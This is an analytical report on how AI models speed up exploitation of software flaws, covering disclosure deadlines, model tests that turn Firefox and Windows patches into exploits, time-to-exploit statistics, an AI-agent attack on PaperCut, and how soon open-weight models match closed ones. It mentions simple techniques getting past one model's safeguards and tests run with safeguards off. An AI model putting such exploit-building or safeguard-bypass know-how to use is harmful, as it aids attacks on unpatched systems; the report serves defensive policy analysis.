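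Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because its reports usually cover one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to complete the chain could find other flaws anyway. That argument depended on the skill being scarce and on there being few missed deadlines. AI models make the skill less scarce, and a 30-day limit applied to several reports a week could lead to many more missed deadlines. Attackers' growing abilities therefore make long deadlines dangerous, but they also make it more dangerous to publish a flaw that is still unfixed when a short deadline passes.

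Anthropic's new limits of 30 and 45 days, announced three days after Project Zero's, allow more time for fixes. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies them by a rising rate of rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds a known flaw, but gives no figures. Anthropic will agree separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in shared technical standards. It also sets deadlines by severity, which Silvanovich rejects, arguing that severity doesn't change the chance of an attacker finding the flaw. But severity does change how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw, so it is still a good reason to fix some flaws first.

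### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

In a 2010 study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested how publicly disclosing a flaw affects how quickly vendors patch it. Using records from 2001 to 2003, they compared flaws that became public before a patch existed with flaws known only to the vendor and the people who reported them. Disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on any given day. If the daily chance were constant, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source companies.

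The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses the data. Its survival curve of the raw figures shows that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer. The blog attributes this to people tending to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and to vendors hurrying to fix those. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took 35 per cent longer than patches for publicly disclosed ones, or 63 per cent longer in a later version of the model.

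But the 35 per cent appears to have the wrong sign. In a Cox regression, the kind of model used here, a positive coefficient means a higher daily chance of a patch and therefore a shorter wait. The averaged coefficient for private reporting is positive, which suggests that privately reported flaws were patched sooner. The coefficients for open-source and more severe flaws are also positive, consistent with the original study's finding that those flaws were patched faster. The model also fits poorly. The model doesn't refute the original estimate, but it doesn't provide the independent support that the blog's conclusion suggests.

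The study measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is only a threat to publish. Evidence on the effect of that threat comes mostly from Project Zero's own experience. One vendor became 40 per cent faster at responding to reports about the same product over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. Neither case has a comparison group, and other pressures on vendors also grew in those years.

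Some of the gain may also have come from delaying fixes for other reports. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fixed the flaws it reported ahead of those without a deadline. A deadline on a few reports can work by moving them up the queue, but if every reporter sets a 30-day deadline, vendors can only meet the deadlines by fixing more flaws per month.

### Volunteers and weak reports

A software company that receives too many vulnerability reports can hire engineers or move them from other work. An open-source project that relies on a few volunteers usually can't do either, and AI has reduced the effort of writing a report much more than the effort of checking one.

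Some projects have responded by discouraging reports. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of other products, stopped offering cash rewards for flaws through the company HackerOne. According to the Center for Internet Security, weak and AI-assisted reports had taken up too much of their time. They still accept reports, but people now have less reason to send guesses in bulk. HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, because flaws were being found faster than maintainers could fix them. Both decisions also remove a reward for good reports.

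Strong models also produce false alarms. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, on five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

The effect of weak reports on a project's output is easy to underestimate. If the maintainers have H hours a week, each report takes t hours to check, a share p of reports are real, and each real flaw takes f hours to fix, then

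fixes per week = H / (t/p + f)

Suppose a project has ten volunteer hours a week, and it takes two hours to check each report and five to fix each real flaw. If 80 per cent of reports are real, the project fixes about 1.3 flaws a week. With the same ten hours, it fixes about 0.7 a week if 20 per cent are real, and one every four and a half weeks if 5 per cent are real.

Anthropic has outside firms check many of its findings before maintainers see them, which raises p. It also says it agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch. Maintainers can ask for unchecked findings, and the new deadlines don't apply to those. The number of unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects has still grown. It was about 1,500 in May 2026, according to the dashboard figures that Openwall (2026) quotes, and about 4,460 by 2 November, according to Anthropic.

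### Fixes written by AI and fixes written in a hurry

AI can write both reports and patches. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. Besides flaws the organisers had planted, they found 18 real ones and produced patches for 11, at an average cost of about $152 per completed task. The Center for Internet Security treats the seven unpatched flaws as a sign that finding flaws is outpacing fixing them. That is fair, but producing 11 patches without a human programmer would also save maintainers a lot of work if the patches were sound.

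How much a ready-made patch helps depends on what share of the reports are real. Suppose it cuts the time a hypothetical project needs to fix a bug from five hours to two, because the maintainers only have to review the patch. If 80 per cent of reports are real, the maintainers can produce two thirds more fixes in the same time. If only 5 per cent are real, they can produce just 7 per cent more, because they spend nearly all their time checking false alarms.

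Human programmers also make mistakes in patches, and their error rate is a baseline for judging patches written by AI. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. Nearly 5 per cent of the fixes harmed the software, and 7 per cent did not fully fix the vulnerability. An incomplete fix can be worse than a late one, because it shows attackers where the flaw is while users believe they are safe.

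Evidence that AI does worse is thin. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) warns that AI-written patches can introduce new risks, and cites a finding that roughly 44 per cent of AI coding tasks introduced them. That figure covers code generation in general, so it can't be compared with Li and Paxson's 5 or 7 per cent. A model has many more chances to go wrong when writing a new feature than when changing a few lines and testing the result against a working exploit. A fair comparison would give models and human programmers the same flaws to fix and count how many fixes failed or broke something.

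For now, maintainers have good reason to test AI-written patches as thoroughly as any other, and testing is already one of the stages that slow vendors down in an emergency. Cutting it short can also do harm that outlasts the faulty patch, because, as Silvanovich notes, users who lose a working feature to a security update are less likely to install the next one.

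## How fast attackers exploit a published patch

Attackers can study a patch as soon as it is public, but turning it into an exploit used to take skilled people weeks. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used. In 2020 the security company Mandiant analysed 25 N-days (flaws that already have a public patch) and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures as examples of the pace of exploitation that AI models are now speeding up.

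The Anthropic team measured how quickly models can write exploits under test conditions. Its members include Carlini, who reported the Ghost flaw. Security companies record when attackers first used each flaw in a real attack, and these records give a very different impression of how much has changed.

### Tests on Firefox and Windows patches

For the Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues used 18 security patches for the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. For each patch, they gave six models the public change to the source code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and did not see the advisory or the original bug report.

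The researchers scored two stages, a proof of concept and a working exploit. The proof of concept had to crash the unpatched engine but not the patched one, which showed that the model had found the right flaw. The working exploit had to read a secret from a file that the engine can't normally access.

Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 patches and working exploits for eight. It finished its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's public models in the test, produced 11 proofs of concept and two exploits. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one exploit each, and the other two models produced none.

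The Windows test covered 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to compare compiled files, using the short public advisory and other material available to an attacker on the day of the patch. All 21 flaws date from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. For older flaws, the training data might have included a published analysis, and a model could have reproduced the answer from it. Xiao and colleagues state this safeguard only for the Windows flaws. The Firefox fixes had been public for at least 90 days when the team tested the models on them.

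Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws, the first after 31 minutes and the last within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It then built eight full exploits for $15,700, or just under $2,000 each, and each one gave an ordinary user account complete control of the machine. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows through 15 of the flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 through 13 each, but none of them completed an exploit. These weaker models were fairly good at locating a flaw from its patch but much worse at turning a crash into a working exploit.

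The times are the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so a single attempt would often take longer or fail. When the team gave three models 50 attempts at each Firefox patch, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept every time for seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one. But an attacker can run several attempts at once and needs only one to work.

The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Companies that use these ratings to postpone updates are relying on the assumption behind them, that the attacker is a human with limited time.

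### Why one exploit came 18 days before the update

The Firefox patches in the test appeared in the public source code a median of 19 days before their release to users. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in less than an hour, from a fix that became public 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. An attacker who started when that fix appeared would have had a working exploit for nearly 18 days before users could install the update.

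The test was a reconstruction that the team ran months later, and nobody used the resulting exploit to attack Firefox users. The 18 days came from Mozilla's release schedule, and the model made it possible to finish an exploit within that time. An exploit that took three weeks to write would have arrived after the update. Mozilla has since moved its smaller releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

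Windows users get a patch on the day it becomes public, but many machines don't install it that day. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues chose Autopatch, as they did Firefox, because it is relatively fast.

### What the tests leave out

Writing the exploit is only part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the models could find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit to them or avoid detection. They ran the Firefox exploits against the JavaScript engine by itself. An attacker would normally need further flaws in the full browser to take over the computer. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. The team also switched off the safeguards on its public models, so an ordinary customer would get less from those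 models than the results show.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a second test, by researchers at universities in Singapore and California, found lower success rates. In each of 100 tasks, drawn from 53 open-source projects, an AI agent received compiled versions of a program from before and after a fix, with no source code or description of the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found and triggered the right flaw in 88 tasks and completed an exploit in 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered the right flaw in 85 and completed an exploit in 6, while Kimi K3 triggered it in 64 and completed no exploits.

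GPT-5.6 completed more exploits when it had the patch. On 20 of the tasks, it completed two exploits with only the vulnerable program and five when it also had the fixed one. When Wijayadi and colleagues turned on standard protections against memory attacks, GPT-5.6 repeated only two of its 20 earlier successes. If it still failed the other 80 tasks, its success rate against protected programs would be about 2 per cent.

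Mythos Preview's eight exploits from 21 Windows patches look much better than the result from Wijayadi and colleagues, but the tasks differed as well as the models. The Windows test included an advisory and the names of functions, which Wijayadi and colleagues withheld. Their fixes were also harder to spot, because the median update changed about 1,000 lines across 30 files. Only results on the same tasks can show progress. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an early study in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87 per cent of a set of disclosed flaws, a higher rate than Mythos Preview's, even though agents have not become worse since.

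### Why the average time-to-exploit is negative

Google-owned Mandiant publishes the best-known record of attackers' speed. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack, and is negative if the attack came first. The table combines figures from SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* (2024) and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

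| Flaws from | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days |

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reads the latest value as a sign that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. That is a fair reading, but it says little about how fast attackers work from a patch. The average mixes zero-days, where the attack came first, with N-days, where the patch came first:

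mean = (1 − z) × d − z × b

Here z is the share of zero-days, d is the average delay for N-days, and b is the average number of days by which zero-day attacks precede the patch. If d is 60 days and b is 20, the mean is 12 days with 60 per cent zero-days and 4 days with 70 per cent. The mean drops by two thirds even though no attacker is faster.

The share of zero-days rose from about 60 per cent in 2020–2022 to about 70 per cent in 2023, SC Media reports, partly because defenders became better at detecting them. That rise can't explain the whole drop in the mean from 32 days to 5. Ten more percentage points of zero-days lower the mean by a tenth of d + b, so d + b would have to be 270 days to account for the full 27-day drop. Attackers probably also became faster at exploiting N-days.

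Among the exploited flaws of 2023, Mandiant counted 97 zero-days and 41 N-days, which are flaws first exploited after a patch is available. Attackers exploited 12 per cent of the N-days within a day of the patch, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024). Only two took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. Some of that difference may come from the date of the analysis, because a 2024 report cannot include 2023 flaws that attackers first exploited after it was written.

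For an early-access programme, these N-day figures matter more than the minus seven figure. If friendly researchers find a flaw before anyone else, attackers can exploit it only after the fix becomes visible or someone rediscovers the flaw. In 2023, the typical N-day attack came between one week and one month after the patch was released.

Time-to-exploit also measures only the time until the first attack. Two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server in 2025 before there was a patch, and three more exploited it afterwards. The flaw is recorded as a zero-day, although an organisation that patched at once would have escaped the last three groups.

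### The first month after disclosure

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of exploited flaws that is longer than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 2026*, by VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026), reports that attackers had exploited 28.96 per cent of the flaws added to the list in 2025 on or before the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. The share fell to 23.43 per cent in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). By this measure, the months when AI companies began warning about their models look no worse than 2024.

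The full distribution, from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), is more informative.

| First known attack, counted from CVE publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | January–June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

In half of 2026, attackers began exploiting almost as many flaws in the month after publication as they did in all of 2025. If they were getting better at working from patches and advisories, it would show up in this row. But the combined share of the top two rows hardly moved, from 38.0 to 38.6 per cent, so some of the shift could come from CVEs being published a little earlier relative to the attacks. The median delay fell from 120 days to 80, mostly because very old flaws made up less of the list.

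A CVE's publication date is also only a rough guide to when attackers could have learned of a flaw. In *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex than the dates suggest. Copy Fail, for example, was fixed three weeks before its CVE was published. An attack during those weeks would count as coming before publication, even if the attacker had learned everything about the flaw from the patch.

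Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) gives a much shorter delay. The median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's KEV catalogue fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 days in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. VulnCheck's median for 2025 is 120 days, but Rapid7 counts only severe flaws published that year, while VulnCheck includes 111 that were more than four years old when attackers first used them. Rapid7's measure also depends on how quickly CISA updates its catalogue, and flaws from late 2025 may not have had time to appear in it.

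Rapid7 also cites a drop from 338 to 65 in the number of flaws that a public score rated as likely targets but nobody had yet attacked. It concludes that attackers now use such flaws almost at once. But the average score fell in the same period, so fewer flaws may have been rated as likely targets.

### The flaws that nobody attacks

All these averages leave out the flaws that attackers never used, which are the great majority. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). Among severe flaws, Rapid7 puts the share at 0.8 per cent. The chance that attackers exploit a given flaw within t days is

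P(t) = q × F(t)

where q is the share of flaws that attackers ever exploit and F(t) is the share of those that they exploit within t days. If q is 1 per cent and F is 56 per cent after a month, roughly one flaw in 180 comes under attack in its first month. A manager who hears that the average flaw is attacked a week before its patch would get a very different idea.

There is also an error in the other direction, because nobody records unnoticed attacks. CPO Magazine reports that first-attack dates are often unpublished or estimated, and Mandiant regards its figures as conservative. The true q is therefore higher and the true delays are shorter, though nobody knows by how much.

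Attackers choose which flaws to exploit, which explains much of the gap between Anthropic's test results and the record of real attacks. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 16 of the 39 patches in Anthropic's tests, or 41 per cent, while attackers use about 1 per cent of published flaws. Criminals did not have Mythos Preview, but they also leave many existing exploits unused. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) reports that 72 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2023 with a public exploit or proof of concept had no known attack. Many flaws are in products that few people run, or give an attacker nothing of value.

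Mandiant found that a flaw's difficulty and its value to attackers were better predictors of how soon it was exploited than publicity was. Attackers quickly used a simple login flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was published. A memory flaw in Fortinet's VPN software attracted attention and public exploits immediately, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to get past several layers of protection. AI should make the biggest difference to flaws like Fortinet's, which are valuable but hard to exploit. It would change little for simple flaws like the plugin's, or for flaws of no value to attackers.

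### How much of the change comes from AI

Most of the drop in Mandiant's series came too early for today's models to have caused it. The mean had fallen from 63 days to 5 by 2023, and the minus-seven figure covers attacks up to the end of 2025, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Rapid7 attributes the faster attacks of 2025 partly to AI and partly to criminals who specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access to others.

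The evidence for 2026 is stronger. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, which is two thirds more per month (Greig, 2026, *Google*, a news article for The Record). Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly weaponising dangerous flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. This is the pattern one would expect if AI were helping attackers read patches. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. Yet Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote it, said only that attackers might find AI more useful for analysing patches than for discovering zero-days. Monthly disclosures also doubled over those eight months, so attackers had more flaws to choose from and could have exploited more of them without AI.

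Attackers are known to have used AI in a few cases. In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, though mistakes in how they used it probably spoiled the attack, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The attack on PaperCut, a print-management program, went much further. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay in the venture capital firm a16z's newsletter, summarises an investigation by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August one operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits, took a list of targets from an internet scanning service and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

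In the PaperCut campaign, AI agents handled both targeting and delivery, which partly addresses the objection that Anthropic's tests left these out. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so withholding the most advanced models would not have stopped them. But this is only one campaign, and we can't estimate from it what share of the 141 exploited flaws involved AI.

Counting confirmed cases will always underestimate how often attackers use AI. Google recognised AI's involvement in the May exploit from signs such as an invented severity score in the code, which a more careful criminal would have deleted. A better test would compare how quickly attackers exploited easy and difficult flaws over time. If AI is responsible for the faster attacks, the delay should have shrunk most for difficult flaws like Fortinet's, which few attackers used to have the skill to exploit. It should have shrunk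 at least as much for easy flaws if the cause is better-organised crime. The records so far support the view that AI contributed to faster attacks in 2026, but they give no good basis for estimating how much.

### Ending a window on the day patches ship

If a developer gives selected defenders early access to a model, then opens it to everyone the day software makers release their patches, attackers get a powerful tool for reading those patches when the fewest machines have installed them.

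Waiting longer helps, up to a point. Let k be the number of days between a patch becoming visible and the model's general release. If attackers need a_old days to write an exploit with the tools they already have, and a_new days with the new model, the exploit is ready on day

e = min(a_old, k + a_new)

In an invented example, attackers need 21 days with their present tools and a few hours with the model. If the developer doesn't wait at all, the exploit is ready on the first day. On Qualys' curve, 85 per cent of vulnerable instances are still open then. Waiting a week brings that down to 63 per cent, and waiting three weeks brings it down to 33. Any further delay gains nothing for this particular flaw, because attackers finish on day 21 without the model. (Qualys counts from the KEV listing, so the true shares in the first days are probably higher.)

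The extra weeks therefore help most with flaws that are hard to exploit. They give almost no help with flaws as simple as Ghost's, because a_old is already short. They also can't protect machines that take as long to patch as the Cisco routers, because attackers with ordinary tools would be ready to exploit the flaw long before those machines were patched.

The wait is harder to plan because it has to be counted from when the fix becomes visible, which for Firefox 148 was 18 days before users could install it, and because attackers may sometimes not need the fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before its public patch, from only a rough idea of what it was about.

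Patches from an access programme also arrive over several months. If the window closes on a fixed date, owners have months to install the first fixes and no time to install the last ones. A developer could set the closing date a few weeks after the last batch of dangerous fixes. It could also ask software makers to hold back new fixes near the end, but only if nobody is likely to rediscover the flaws in the meantime.

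## How soon comparable models reach other hands

A defender-first window lasts at most until someone else offers the same capability, though the developer can end it sooner. Another closed model, one that people can use only through its developer, matched Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. Open-weight models took four to seven months, depending on the test.

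### The yardstick

Most of the comparisons that give dates come from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which uses two kinds of hacking test. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours.

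AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Real company networks are usually harder to attack, because the simulation has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

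Mythos Preview also improved. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI published results on 13 May for a newer version that completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. A rival could therefore match the April version and still be behind Anthropic.

### Which models caught up, and when

The table lists models that matched or beat Mythos Preview, or came so close that chance could explain the difference. Closed models come first.

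| Available | Model | Evaluation | Result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (closed) | AISI expert-level tasks | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (closed) | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| By July 2026 | Best two released closed models | The Last Ones | 6 and 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 in May |
| By October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Epoch's Cyber ECI | 171 each | 165 |
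| Announced 14 August, weights public by early September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Attempts to build an exploit | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Three new AISI ranges | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5 of June 2026 | – |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored less than three points higher than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, and Mythos Preview's own score differs by more than four points between two AISI reports, so the two models were about equal. By July the best released models did as well on The Last Ones as the improved Mythos Preview, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

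The two institutes tested the American closed models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions have them on, so a competitor's release only partly ends defenders' head start. Open-weight models limit it more firmly because users can remove the safeguards.

The first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. It produced 50 exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference, 12 per cent against 14, could easily be chance. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial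 reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor, but the exploit count supports its claim.

According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai also staged its release, giving the model only to trusted partners at first and publishing the weights within about three weeks.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, is missing from the table even though it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 per cent of the time, so this result alone doesn't rule out parity, but the rest of the joint assessment does. K3 averaged 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6. It also never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, while the leading models did so on an average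 of 20.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking, and the company said it had held back some of that ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reported the announcement on 24 October, eleven days before the weights became public.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in two stages of training, removed that material from both, and kept the general coding tasks. The released version solved 81 per cent of Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the material. The earlier K3 had scored 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

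The test is an internal Moonshot benchmark built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choice, with the usual protections switched on.

No Mythos Preview score on this test is public, so the test can't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up. K3.1 Pro's 81 per cent isn't comparable with the 41 per cent of patches that Mythos Preview turned into exploits in Anthropic's tests, because the flaws, the hints and the definition of success all differ. Such differences can change scores a lot. For running code of its choice, K3 scored 33 per cent on Moonshot's test and zero on ExploitBench.

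The test does allow a comparison between Moonshot's own models, and by that measure the cut was small. The released model kept 48 of the 57.5 points that Moonshot had gained since K3. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, an attacker could make up the loss by allowing four or five attempts per flaw instead of three. Real tasks vary, and some may have become impossible for the released model, but for many flaws an attacker probably needs only some extra computing to offset the cut.

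In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open-weight model performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. Because this comparison did not rely on Moonshot's figures, it is the best evidence that the open-weight models had passed the April level.

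### Forecasts and estimates of the lag

In spring 2026 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, predicted that open-weight models would catch up in roughly six months, or around October. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits about a month earlier, and the evidence was stronger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which arrived a month later. His forecast was very good for one made just after one of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured.

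In July AISI published its own estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which pairs an open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from four months earlier on 70 narrow tasks, but on the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that this didn't predict how soon anyone would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. But GLM-5.3's announcement and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights both fell between early August and early November, four to seven months after 7 April. In December AISI judged that the gap had broadly held.

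The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate, from an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, which no open-weight model had quite matched by late October, though some scores rest on only a few tests.

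Epoch's figure is longer than AISI's mainly because Epoch counts back from October, when it published, while AISI counts from the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would give a lag of four to five months for the same scores. AISI's figure is a better estimate of how long a new capability takes to become downloadable, while Epoch's measures how far behind someone using the best open-weight model is on a given day.

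Moonshot has also suggested a minimum delay. It says it does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed that rule, defenders could count on three months between a closed model's public release and the release of a comparable open-weight model. Other developers don't have to follow it, though, and keeping one model private doesn't stop the three months from starting when a competitor releases a comparable model. GPT-5.5 was released publicly within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement.

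A developer planning a window today should therefore expect about five months before open-weight models catch up, and shouldn't rely on more than four. On Qualys' curve, patches take three months to reach 88 per cent of vulnerable machines, which leaves one or two months to find, confirm and fix the flaws.

### Weaker models with more attempts or better tools

Some of the flaws Mythos Preview finds are easy enough for weaker models to find. Attackers don't have to wait for a comparable model to find these flaws, so defenders have less time to patch them.

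Repeated attempts can make up for a lower success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number needed for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

Mythos Preview succeeded in 30 per cent of its attempts at The Last Ones in April. At that rate, an attacker would need seven attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At Kimi K3's rate of 10 per cent, the attacker would need 22. The extra attempts may be cheap. AISI put the cost of a full run on a range at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. But repetition doesn't help if the model can't get past some step. It also works much better for writing an exploit on the attacker's own computer than for breaking into a live network, where each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

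Good tools can help a small model too. Microsoft built a small security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, into a system of several cooperating AI agents that looks for flaws. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the system scored 96 per cent on CyberGym, a widely used benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce known flaws in real software. Criminals could build a similar system around a small open-weight model.

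Scores that high also make CyberGym a poor way to judge when other models have caught up, because they leave little room to distinguish good models from the best ones. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Zhipu claimed a higher CyberGym score for GLM-5.3 than for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Zhipu also says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects, including operating systems and browser engines. This claim matters more for the defenders' window, because some of these may well be flaws that defenders with early access had already found and were still waiting to fix.

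### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is usually cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Forkast reports that Anthropic had earlier complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Forkast adds that Moonshot did not respond to questions about the accusation.

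If distillation is an important way rivals catch up, restricting access directly lengthens the window. Outsiders can't get the model's answers to copy, and a few dozen vetted organisations are easier to monitor than millions of customers. Safeguards would also help, because copiers can't train on exploits the model refuses to write. This could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work, and The Decoder reads the results as support for the accusation. But a company that had copied nothing could have got the same results by training its model on little security material.

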